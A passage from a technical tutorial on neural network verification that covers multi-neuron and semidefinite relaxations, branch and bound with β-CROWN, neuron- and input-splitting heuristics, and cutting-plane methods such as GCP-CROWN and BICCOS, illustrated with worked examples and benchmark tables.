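Relaxing the neurons together helps only because of the joint limit on z1 and z2. If the verifier had only the separate bounds of −2 and 2 on each, it would have to include the corner (2, 2), where the outputs add up to 4, and the joint relaxation would be no tighter than the two separate triangles. Bound propagation can supply the joint limit, since it can bound z1 + z2 as easily as z1 alone.

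The verifiers kPoly and PRIMA apply this approach to small groups of neurons in the same layer. A group of k neurons has up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, and a layer with 100 unstable neurons contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Tools must therefore keep the groups small and choose them carefully.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations start from an exact description of the ReLU with a quadratic equation:

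a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a² = a·z.

The equation requires a to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger one. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, which makes the equation linear. It then links all the neurons by requiring the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, which means that any expression that would be a square in the original variables can't be negative.

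For P, the argument fits in a few lines. Let s = a1 + a2 and d = a1 − a2. Adding the two quadratic equations and doubling the result gives

s² + d² = 2·x1·s + 2·x2·d.

Since (d − x2)² ≥ 0, we have 2·x2·d − d² ≤ x2² ≤ 1. This leaves s² − 2·x1·s ≤ 1, or (s − x1)² ≤ 1 + x1² ≤ 2. Hence N = s ≤ 1 + √2, about 2.41. This bound is looser than the joint inequality but enough to prove P, with a lower bound of 0.09 on the margin.

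| Relaxation | Lower bound for P | Lower bound for Q |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN with both slopes at 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| α-CROWN, or a linear program with triangles | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Each neuron over both inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both neurons together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite one when a layer has only one neuron. For example, if a single input z lies between −1 and 3, the triangle relaxation allows an output of at most 0.75 at z = 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows up to 0.87.

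### How these methods compare in practice

Wang and colleagues compared several of these tools with β-CROWN, which combines triangle-strength bounds with many splits. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that each tool certified, with the average time per image in brackets. OptC2V comes from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. The last column shows the percentage of images that withstood an attack, which is an upper limit on what any verifier could certify.

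| Network | CROWN | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0 (0.7 s) | 44.1 (307 s) | 42.9 (137 s) | 51.0 (159 s) | 69.9 (102 s) | 84.2 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 15.8 (3 s) | 34.7 (477 s) | 43.6 (55 s) | 59.8 (42 s) | 72.7 (7 s) | 73.2 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 71.1 (21 s) | 73.6 (40 s) | 77.1 (102 s) | 77.5 (11 s) | 79.3 (3 s) | 80.4 |
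| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 (43 s) | 45.9 (346 s) | – | 48.3 (176 s) | 51.6 (15 s) | 55.0 |

Tighter relaxations help. On the small convolutional network, PRIMA, which doesn't need the splits that β-CROWN does, certified almost four times as many images as CROWN. But β-CROWN certified more images on every network in the table, and took less time than PRIMA. β-CROWN's developers reported these results in 2021, and the tools did not all run on the same hardware (CROWN, for instance, ran on a CPU).

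SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier that runs on GPUs, is much slower. It takes two to three hours per property, so checking 200 images against all ten labels would take about 5,400 GPU-hours. Wang and colleagues therefore quoted its results from the original paper. On a digit classifier with ε = 0.3, SDP-FO certified 43.4% of the images and took more than 20 hours per image. PRIMA certified 44.5% at 136 seconds per image, and β-CROWN certified 70.5% at 21 seconds per image.

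β-CROWN also certified more images than SDP-FO on all six CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison. On one of them, even plain CROWN did better than SDP-FO, with 41.5% against 40.0%. A semidefinite relaxation can be tight in theory and still give a poor bound if the solver stops before it converges, and Wang and colleagues mention that SDP-FO sometimes has trouble converging.

In tests on 100 images and two networks, β-CROWN's lower bound was tighter than SDP-FO's for every image and took an average of 3 minutes to compute, compared with 178 for SDP-FO. A linear program using the triangle relaxation gave much looser bounds than either method.

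### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact on one and loose on another. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies which functions have at least one finite ReLU network for which a given relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box. It considers continuous piecewise linear functions, which are exactly the functions ReLU networks compute.

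Triangle relaxations can give an exact upper bound for the absolute value where IBP does not. For x in [−1, 1], |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). IBP bounds each term by 1, so its upper bound on the sum is 2. The triangles bound the terms by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which sum to 1, the exact maximum. Earlier work by Mirman and colleagues had shown that no network for |x| makes IBP exact. IBP can still come arbitrarily close, because every continuous function on a bounded region has an approximating network whose IBP bounds are within any chosen error.

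| Relaxation | Monotone, one input | Convex, one input | Any, one input | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | see below |

With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails to give exact bounds for max(x, y). The usual network computes y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, the relaxation bounds this above by (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite network for max(x, y) gives exact bounds on every box with the triangle relaxation, even though evaluating the function at two corners of a box gives its exact range, because max(x, y) never falls when either input rises.

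Multi-neuron relaxations go further but have a barrier of their own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, considered the tightest possible relaxation that handles one layer at a time, with all its neurons together. In their example, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], the first layer computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

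and the later layers compute f = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. If u1 and u2 are both positive, they add up to −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 1. If either is zero, its own term is already 1. The true minimum of f is therefore 1.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give (u1, u2) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0. The network never produces this point, but a layer-by-layer relaxation can't exclude it, because the constraints on later layers don't refer to the input. The relaxation therefore can't give a lower bound above 0.

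Mao and colleagues proved that the gap can be arbitrarily large. The problem remains if the relaxation handles any fixed number of consecutive layers together, and it also affects sigmoid and tanh networks. N doesn't have this problem because it has only one hidden layer. Its output is linear in a1 and a2, and a linear function has the same range over a set as over the smallest convex set that contains it.

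Two changes can restore exact bounds with multi-neuron relaxations. The first is to add ReLUs to the network without changing its function, and Mao and colleagues showed that a polynomial number is enough. Every continuous piecewise linear function therefore has some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. The triangle relaxation does not have this property. The second change is to divide the input region into convex pieces, which can also make the triangle relaxation exact, but with more pieces.

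### A tighter relaxation or more splits

When α-CROWN's bound is still negative, a user can spend more time on each bound or compute many quick bounds on smaller problems. Wang and colleagues report results for three verifiers that use the same rule for choosing splits, tested on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 network with a one-hour limit for each property.

| Verifier | Relaxation | Subproblems on average | Time on average | Timeouts |
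|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD+ | Triangle strength | 195,480 | 808 s | 20% |
| Active sets | Tighter than triangle | 12,005 | 382 s | 7% |
| β-CROWN | Triangle strength | 509,609 | 226 s | 6% |

Compared with BDD+, the tighter relaxation reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 16 and halved the time. In the comparison between β-CROWN and the active-set verifier, the bound's speed on a GPU mattered more than its tightness. β-CROWN examined 42 times as many subproblems but finished sooner because each took roughly a seventieth of the time.

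For most networks, I would therefore optimise the slopes first and then split. If the proof fails after the first pass, its intermediate bounds can serve as a starting point for the search, as Li and colleagues note. If L is only slightly negative, a few splits may be enough.

More tightening can help when many neurons are unstable and the network is small. On the fully connected digit classifiers in their comparison, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget solving mixed-integer programs to tighten some of the intermediate bounds before splitting. Every subproblem benefits from those bounds. A verifier can also compute a joint inequality such as a1 + a2 ≤ 2 once and add it to every subproblem as a cut.

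## Splitting into cases: branch and bound with β-CROWN

When a single triangle relaxation covers the whole input square, no choice of slopes lifts the bound for P, the claim that N ≤ 2.5, above −0.5. A verifier can do better by treating inputs with z1 ≥ 0 and inputs with z1 < 0 separately, because the first ReLU is linear in each case and needs no approximation. Branch and bound keeps splitting this way until a quick bound settles every case. Land and Doig described the general method in 1960, and the mixed-integer solvers discussed earlier use a form of it.

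### Pick, split, bound, discard, repeat

The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, each consisting of the input region and the splits made so far. The list starts with only the original problem.

1. Pick a subproblem from the list, for example the one with the lowest bound.
2. Split it by choosing an unstable neuron and creating two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0.
3. Compute a lower bound L on the margin in each new subproblem, and run the network on at least one input from the region in case it is a counterexample.
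4. Discard every new subproblem with L > 0 and put the others on the list.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, a counterexample turns up, or time or memory runs out.

If the list is empty, the property holds, because the two halves of each split together cover the subproblem they came from. The table shows the whole search for P, with CROWN computing the bounds.

| Subproblem | Linear lower bound on the margin | L | Next step |
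|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | Split the first neuron |
| z1 < 0 | 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 0.5 | Discard |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | Split the second neuron |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | Discard |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | Discard |

Proving P takes two splits, which leave three final cases. The mixed-integer solver went through the same five subproblems but solved a linear program for each, whereas CROWN needs only a few multiplications per subproblem.

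If the verifier stops early, the lowest L among the current cases is still a sound bound for the whole region. After the first split of P, this bound is −0.5, the same as before, because the case z1 ≥ 0 is as hard as the original problem. Often a split doesn't improve the bound until the resulting cases are split further.

### Older solvers as special cases

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues showed in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) that several solvers with very different origins are all forms of branch and bound. They differ in how they pick a subproblem, split it and bound it. Reluplex splits a neuron after repairing it too many times. Its relaxation is looser than the triangle because it replaces the sloping upper side with the flat limit a ≤ u, and its repairs amount to a search for a counterexample. Planet, Ehlers's solver based on the triangle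 relaxation, fixes neurons as on or off one at a time.

A longer version of the work, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), adds three methods to the list. ReluVal splits input ranges and bounds each piece by passing linear expressions through the layers. A 2019 method by Royo and colleagues also splits input ranges, and chooses which input to split by how strongly it affects the bounds of the unstable neurons. ReluVal's successor Neurify, one of the five verifiers in König's comparison, splits neurons and calls a linear-programming solver.

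Seeing the solvers this way let Bunel and colleagues swap out individual parts. Planet builds its relaxation once and keeps the same intermediate bounds l and u throughout the search. Bunel and colleagues kept Planet's splits and triangles but recomputed every l and u after each split, and the new solver did much better on 188 ACAS Xu properties. Their best variant, BaBSB, also split inputs instead of neurons and used a quick bound to choose which input to split. It solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour on one processor core, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate in roughly a hundredth of the time.

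The better bounds took longer to compute. BaBSB averaged 1.8 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it had far fewer subproblems to examine. In separate tests on networks built for the purpose, Bunel and colleagues found that every solver was quick when a property held or failed by a wide margin and slow when the minimum margin was close to zero. A small margin leaves little room for error in the bound, so the search has to split more finely.

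### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

An input split cuts the region into smaller boxes. For P, halving the range of x1 leaves z1 and z2 between −2 and 1 in the left-hand box. The upper lines there are a ≤ (z + 2)/3, and the bound on the margin is 1.17. In the right-hand box the bound is −0.17. Cutting that box at x2 = 0 raises the bound to exactly 0 on both pieces, which would be enough for P in exact arithmetic but leaves no room for rounding. Halving the range of x1 again in each piece raises the bound to at least 0.17. If the test is L > 0, the proof takes four input splits and five boxes, compared with two splits and three cases when the verifier splits neurons.

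Input splits also have advantages. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* points out that every subproblem is still a plain box, so it is never empty and any bounding method works on it unchanged. A smaller box also tightens the intermediate bounds in every layer, whereas a split on a deep neuron does not directly tighten the bounds in earlier layers. Input splitting works for smooth activation functions too, because any curve is almost straight on a short enough interval. As the boxes shrink, the bounds approach the true values, so the search eventually ends unless the minimum margin is exactly zero.

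Splitting inputs becomes impractical when a network has many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only neurons, an approach that earlier work had found far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Bunel and colleagues found little difference between halving the longest side of the box and splitting neurons.

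### What plain CROWN loses after a split

CROWN is much faster than a linear-programming solver, so Xu and colleagues built a verifier that ran it inside branch and bound. However, CROWN uses only half of the information in a neuron split. In the subproblem z1 ≥ 0, it can replace the first ReLU with the exact line a1 = z1, but it still minimises over the whole input box, including inputs where z1 is negative.

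Q, the claim that N ≥ x1 − 0.5, shows how much this can cost. α-CROWN proves Q without any splits, so a real verifier would stop there, but suppose that it splits the first neuron anyway. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the margin satisfies

a1 + a2 − x1 + 0.5 ≥ (x1 + x2) + α2(x1 − x2) − x1 + 0.5 = α2·x1 + (1 − α2)·x2 + 0.5.

The two coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the minimum over the square is −0.5 for every slope α2, at the corner (−1, −1). The best bound before the split was +0.5, so the split has made the bound worse. This happens because the minimum is at a corner outside the case, where z1 = −2 and the line a1 = z1 gives −2 instead of the ReLU's value of 0.

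Splitting the second neuron as well doesn't help. It makes the network linear in all four cases, but CROWN still minimises each linear function over the full square.

| Neurons that are on | Margin of Q | Minimum over the whole square | Minimum within the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x1 + 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| first only | x2 + 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| second only | 0.5 − x2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

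The verifier has four negative bounds and no neurons left to split, so it can't prove the property even though the property is true. Branch and bound with plain CROWN is therefore incomplete.

### Deriving the β term

Wang and colleagues repaired this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for moving a constraint into the function that one wants to minimise. Take any number β ≥ 0. In the case z1 ≥ 0 the product βz1 is never negative, so

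f ≥ f − βz1 for every input in the case.

A lower bound on f − βz1 over the whole box is therefore a sound lower bound on f within the case. Outside the case, z1 is negative, so subtracting βz1 raises the function at the inputs that lowered the bound without belonging to the case. For a split with z < 0, the verifier adds βz instead.

For Q in the case z1 ≥ 0, the bound becomes

(α2 − β)·x1 + (1 − α2 − β)·x2 + 0.5,

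and its minimum over the square is

L = 0.5 − |α2 − β| − |1 − α2 − β|.

With α2 = 0.5 and β = 0.5, both coefficients are zero and L = +0.5, the true minimum. When z1 < 0, a1 = 0 and the verifier adds βz1, and the same values of α2 and β again give +0.5. In the table of four fully split cases, a multiplier of 0.5 on each neuron raises every bound from −0.5 to +0.5.

The general method changes CROWN's backward pass in one place. Let cᵢ be the coefficient of a neuron's output aᵢ when the pass reaches its layer. CROWN converts cᵢ into a coefficient of the pre-activation zᵢ, and β-CROWN then adds the multiplier to this new coefficient or subtracts it.

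| Neuron | Coefficient of zᵢ |
|---|---|
| Unstable, not split, cᵢ ≥ 0 | cᵢαᵢ |
| Unstable, not split, cᵢ < 0 | cᵢsᵢ |
| Split with zᵢ ≥ 0 | cᵢ − βᵢ |
| Split with zᵢ < 0 | βᵢ |

The pass then replaces zᵢ by the weighted sum from the previous layer, as before. The multiplier thus spreads to every neuron that feeds the split one, and can change the sign of a coefficient and with it the line that CROWN uses for an earlier ReLU. At the input, the result is again a linear function, with coefficients A and a constant B that now depend on the slopes and the multipliers:

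L(α, β) = A·x̂ + B − ε·Σ|Aᵢ|.

The verifier searches for the best values of β and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. After each step, it clips α to the range from 0 to 1 and replaces any negative β with 0. For Q, suppose that α2 starts at 0.5, the value that α-CROWN found before the split, and β starts at 0. L is then −0.5 and rises at a rate of 2 as β grows. With a step size of 0.1, β moves to 0.2, where L = −0.1, and then to 0.4, where L = 0.3, so two steps are enough for a proof.

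Stopping the optimization early is safe because every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. A bad choice of β only makes the bound loose. For example, β = 2 gives L = −2.5. With all multipliers at 0, β-CROWN is the same as CROWN, and for fixed α and β, a β-CROWN pass takes about as much work as a CROWN pass.

The new term doesn't improve the bound for P. In its open case z1 ≥ 0, the linear bound is lowest at (1, 1), where z1 = 2, so the minimum already satisfies the split. Subtracting βz1 would lower L to −0.5 − 2β, so the best multiplier is β = 0. The multiplier improves the bound only when the minimum falls outside the case.

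### Empty cases and completeness

Some combinations of splits contain no inputs. N has none of these, since each of its four patterns occupies a triangle of the square. But suppose the same layer had a third neuron with z3 = x1 + 0.5. If z1 and z2 are both non-negative, their sum 2·x1 is too, so z3 is at least 0.5. The case with z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 and z3 < 0 is therefore empty, but a search that splits one neuron at a time can easily create it.

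Plain CROWN bounds the margin over the whole box even when a case is empty, meaning that no input satisfies its splits. If the bound is still negative once every neuron has been split, the verifier can't split the case further or find a counterexample in it. Xu and colleagues had to call a linear-programming solver to rule out such cases.

The multipliers can do this job too. Give the first two neurons a multiplier of β and the third a multiplier of 2β. The extra terms add up to

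−βz1 − βz2 + 2βz3 = −2β·x1 + 2β(x1 + 0.5) = β.

The inputs cancel, so L rises by β, and β can be arbitrarily large. A bound that grows without limit proves that the case is empty, because any input in it would have a finite margin. The verifier needs no special test for empty cases, because it discards any case as soon as L is positive.

These pieces make the method complete. Splitting n unstable neurons produces at most 2ⁿ final cases. In each, the network is linear, no slopes remain, and L is a concave function of the multipliers, so gradient ascent with suitable steps reaches its maximum. By linear programming duality, that maximum is the exact minimum of the margin within the case, or infinite if the case is empty. Each final case therefore ends in a proof or a real counterexample. If the ascent stops too soon, the bound remains sound, but the verifier may not detect an empty case. Wang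 and colleagues suggest choosing the step size by line search in the final cases to guarantee convergence. They also observe that the search usually finishes or times out long before splitting every neuron.

This guarantee depends on each ReLU becoming linear after one split. A sigmoid stays curved on both sides of any split, so no finite number of splits makes the network linear, and completeness is hard to guarantee.

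### Comparison with the linear program

Verifiers before 2020 mostly bounded each subproblem with a linear program. The program used the exact line for every split neuron, the triangle for every other unstable neuron, and the constraints z ≥ 0 or z < 0 from the splits. Wang and colleagues proved that, for fixed l and u, the best α and β give exactly this program's optimum. The multipliers β are the dual variables of the split constraints, just as the slopes α correspond to dual variables of the triangle's lower sides.

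Like α-CROWN, β-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program when it also optimises the intermediate bounds. Each l and u can have its own multipliers. In the example from the previous section, a third neuron has pre-activation z3 = x1 − N, and the property requires its output a3 to stay below 0.4. In the case z1 ≥ 0, CROWN without multipliers bounds z3 between −2 and 1, whatever the slope α2. A linear program that uses these values allows a3 = 2/3, and its bound on the margin is −0.27. With α2 = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the upper bound on z3 falls to 0, so the third neuron is always off and the bound on the margin rises to 0.4.

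Wang and colleagues found that recomputing all intermediate bounds for every subproblem took too long on their networks, so they optimised these bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards updated only the bounds of the neurons they split. This made the bounds of each subproblem looser but let the search examine many more subproblems. Bunel and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017. Their solver already spent over a second on each subproblem, so it was well worth spending extra time on tighter bounds to reduce the number of subproblems.

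### The experiments of 2021

β-CROWN runs many subproblems side by side. Each round takes a batch from the list, splits every member, and optimises the bounds of all the new subproblems together for 20 steps of gradient ascent. The batch size ranged from 8 for the largest network to 4,096 for smaller ones, on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. To look for counterexamples, the program runs the network at the input where each linear bound is lowest.

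The main test used three CIFAR-10 classifiers from the 2020 competition, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties each. Each property compared the correct class with one rival, and the time limit was one hour. Each table entry gives the average time and the share of properties that timed out. The two β-CROWN rows differ only in the rule for choosing which neuron to split.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
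|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver | 2,850 s, 68% | 2,418 s, 46% | 2,302 s, 40% |
| Branch and bound with linear programs | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Branch and bound with CROWN, no multipliers | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB, another GPU verifier from 2021 | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, older splitting rule | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
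| β-CROWN, newer splitting rule | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

Timeouts dominate the averages. If each timeout counts as a full hour, three timeouts account for 108 of the 118 seconds in Base's average in the last row, and the other 97 properties took about 10 seconds each on average. The figures for the other verifiers come from their own developers, so differences in hardware also affect the comparison.

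Most of the gap between β-CROWN and the older methods comes from speed per subproblem. On Base, the verifier that uses linear programs examined about 1,000 subproblems per property and spent 2.3 seconds on each. β-CROWN with the newer rule examined 208,000, at about 1,760 per second.

The effect of the multipliers is harder to isolate. The closest comparison is with the verifier of Xu and colleagues, which used CROWN without them. On Deep, where almost every run finished, the average number of subproblems fell from 2,455 to 205 with the older splitting rule, as one would expect if the multipliers tighten the bounds. On Base, however, β-CROWN examined four times as many subproblems as its predecessor but finished in a third of the time because it processed about 13 times as many per second. A faster implementation must have contributed too.

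Wang and colleagues also stopped the search early and counted how many test images it had certified by then. The previous section compared β-CROWN with tighter relaxations. The next table covers other networks from the same study and compares β-CROWN's results with those of CROWN alone and with the share of images that withstood an attack.

| Network | CROWN | β-CROWN | Withstood the attack | Undecided |
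|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 8 layers of 100 | 18.2% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| Digits, 8 layers of 200 | 25.9% | 73.5% | 91.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, wider convolutional, trained on attacks | 21.5% | 46.5% | 65.0% | 18.5% |

On the residual network, the attack and the verifier together settled every image. On the deep digit classifiers, splitting more than doubled or tripled the number of certified images but left almost a fifth of all test images undecided. An undecided image may be robust but need a proof too long to find in the time available, or it may have a counterexample that the attack missed.

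In 2021, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that all verifiers of this kind, including theirs, were limited to networks far smaller than those used for ImageNet. They also tested only the robustness of image classifiers.

### The α,β-CROWN tool today

The method lives on in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has appeared in several earlier comparisons. The original code repository for *β-CROWN* now contains only the commands for reproducing the paper's results, and its developers have merged the algorithm itself into the larger tool. A typical run goes through up to four steps:

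1. Attack the property with projected gradient descent. If this finds a counterexample, the run ends there.
2. Bound the margin over the whole region with α-CROWN, optimising the intermediate and final bounds together. This alone proves the easy properties.
3. If L is still too low, start branch and bound on the GPU. β-CROWN bounds the subproblems, and cuts tighten them further.
4. On smaller networks, hand the problem to a mixed-integer solver, with intermediate bounds from α-CROWN.

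The user can rearrange these steps. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, documents settings for ACAS Xu that run the attack later ("after") instead of first. The same settings turn on input splitting, with 1,000 subproblems per batch, and compute the basic bounds with CROWN. Mixed-integer solving can also run before the first split, as in the 2021 experiments on small digit classifiers. The tool needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks.

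Input splitting is also the natural choice for controllers, whose inputs are a few physical quantities. Li and colleagues describe how the tool divides the region of states into boxes and computes bounds for tens of thousands of them at once. Large boxes far from the boundary of the property are eliminated quickly, and the search concentrates on small boxes where the margin is close to zero.

Since 2021 the tool has also gained a component called GenBaB, which extends neuron splits from ReLUs to other nonlinear functions, as Ladner and colleagues report. Splitting a curved function at a value s creates one subproblem with z ≥ s and one with z ≤ s. The two lines that bound the function fit more closely on each shorter interval, although the function is still not exactly linear on either side.

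*Clip and Verify*, a more recent addition from the α,β-CROWN team at UIUC, reuses linear bounds that the search has already computed. The verifier normally discards a linear bound when L isn't positive, but this method keeps it as a constraint on where a counterexample could be. The constraint can be used to shrink the input box or to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. Constraints from neuron splits can be used in the same way.

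For example, CROWN's first lower bound on P's margin is 0.5 − x1, so the margin can be zero or negative only where x1 ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the remaining box, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2, each upper line is a ≤ 0.8(z + 0.5), and N is at most 0.8(2·x1 + 1), which is at most 2.4. The new lower bound on the margin is 0.1, which proves P without any splits.

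## Choosing splits and reducing the number of cases

Every extra level of splits can double the number of cases. At the speed β-CROWN reached on the Base network in 2021, the final cases would take two and a half minutes for a tree with 18 full levels and 42 hours for one with 28. Whether a run finishes therefore depends heavily on which neurons or inputs the verifier splits, and on whether closing one case helps it close others.

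### Choosing a neuron

A poor choice of neuron wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, so verifiers can rely on rough estimates. BaBSR, a rule from *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, estimates how much each split would raise the bound from numbers that the backward pass has already computed. The central part of its score is

scoreᵢ = max(0, −cᵢ) · (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

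Here cᵢ is the coefficient of the neuron's output when the backward pass reaches it, and the fraction is the height of the upper line above the ReLU at z = 0. The full score also accounts for the neuron's bias.

A neuron with coefficient −1 and bounds of −2 and 2 scores 1. A neuron with coefficient −3 and bounds of −0.1 and 2 scores only 0.29, because its ReLU is almost linear over that range. In P, the claim that N ≤ 2.5, both neurons score 1, so either can be split. In Q, the claim that N ≥ x1 − 0.5, both coefficients are positive, and both scores are zero because the formula measures only the error of the upper lines. The scores are zero even when badly chosen slopes leave the bound at −0.5.

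Filtered smart branching (FSB) checks such estimates before choosing a split. It takes a few neurons with high BaBSR scores, tentatively splits each one, computes a quick bound for both halves, and chooses the neuron with the best result. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues introduced the rule in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021).

The β-CROWN experiments described earlier used an older splitting rule, BaBSR, and a newer one, FSB. On the Base network, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut the average number of subproblems by about 60% and roughly halved both the average time and the timeout rate. The switch made little difference on the Deep network, where most proofs were short.

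Testing every unstable neuron in this way, known as strong branching, would give better choices but take too much computation. With 500 candidates, one split would require 1,000 extra bounds. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to imitate strong branching. The second network takes the network being verified as input, in the form of a graph, and scores its neurons. It doesn't need to be verified itself, because a bad split slows verification without making the result unsound.

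Splits also improve the bound less as the search goes deeper. BaDNB, a verifier by De Palma and colleagues, keeps a running average of how much splits raise the bound. When this average becomes small enough, BaDNB runs more iterations to bound each subproblem.

### Choosing an input

For a network with few inputs, a verifier can use the linear bound to choose which input to split. CROWN subtracts |Aᵢ|·εᵢ for each input, where εᵢ is half the width of the box in that direction, so a simple rule is to halve the box along the input with the largest product.

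The first bound on P's margin is 0.5 − x1. It doesn't contain x2, so the rule halves the range of x1. The bound on the right-hand box doesn't contain x2 either, so the rule halves the range of x1 again there. The three resulting boxes have lower bounds of about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1, which proves P with two splits. The input-splitting proof in the previous section cut the right-hand box at x2 = 0 instead, and needed four splits and five boxes.

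This rule can still lead to a poor choice, because a cut also changes l and u in ways the current coefficients don't reflect. Tools therefore choose splits differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT uses its own heuristic to split inputs on small problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

### General cuts in GCP-CROWN

A verifier can also reduce the number of cases by adding a cut, such as the joint inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2, which tightens many cases at once if bound propagation can use it.

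GCP-CROWN, a 2022 extension of β-CROWN, makes this possible for any linear inequality. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give the general form. A cut may combine pre-activations z, outputs a and the on/off variables δ of the mixed-integer encoding:

h·z + g·a + q·δ ≤ d.

The left side minus d is never positive, so for any multiplier γ ≥ 0

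f ≥ f + γ(h·z + g·a + q·δ − d).

β-CROWN uses the same device for split constraints. The terms in z and a change the coefficients that the backward pass carries. A term in δ tilts the upper line of its neuron by a closed formula, so the verifier needs no linear-programming solver. Gradient ascent then adjusts γ together with α and β.

For P with the cut a1 + a2 ≤ 2, the function to bound is

2.5 − a1 − a2 + γ(a1 + a2 − 2).

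With γ = 0, L is −0.5 as before. L rises with γ and reaches 0 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 1 the outputs cancel and L = 0.5, which proves P without a split.

The original version takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which generates them for its own use. This works well on small networks, but on large ones the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out.

### Cuts from refuted cases

BICCOS, the method that Zhou and colleagues introduce, obtains cuts from the search itself. Each closed case shows that no counterexample has a certain combination of neurons on and off. The corresponding cut is

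(sum of δ over the "on" neurons) − (sum of δ over the "off" neurons) ≤ (number of "on" neurons) − 1.

In the proof of P, the verifier closes the case z1 ≥ 0, z2 < 0. This gives the cut δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0, which excludes δ1 = 1 with δ2 = 0. N produces this pattern in the top quarter of the square, so the cut doesn't hold for every input. The search can still use it because it holds for every possible counterexample.

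On its own, this cut does not help in the tree that produced it, because every other case there differs from the closed one in at least one split and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to remove splits from the closed case. Here the condition z2 < 0 alone gives L = 0.5, so the split of the first neuron was unnecessary and the cut becomes δ2 ≥ 1. The relaxed solution found earlier, with both δ at 0.75, satisfies the original cut but violates the stronger one.

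In general the procedure works as follows:

1. Score each split on the path to a closed case by how much it raised the bound.
2. Keep the splits whose multipliers are positive. Among the others, drop a fixed share with the lowest scores.
3. Recompute the bound. If the case still closes, turn the shorter list into a cut and repeat. If not, stop.

The verifier applies each cut to all open cases. It explores the tree level by level, because a case with fewer splits yields a more general cut. Before the main search, it can grow several small trees with different splits, share the cuts among them, and then continue with only one.

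| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With cuts from a mixed-integer solver | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

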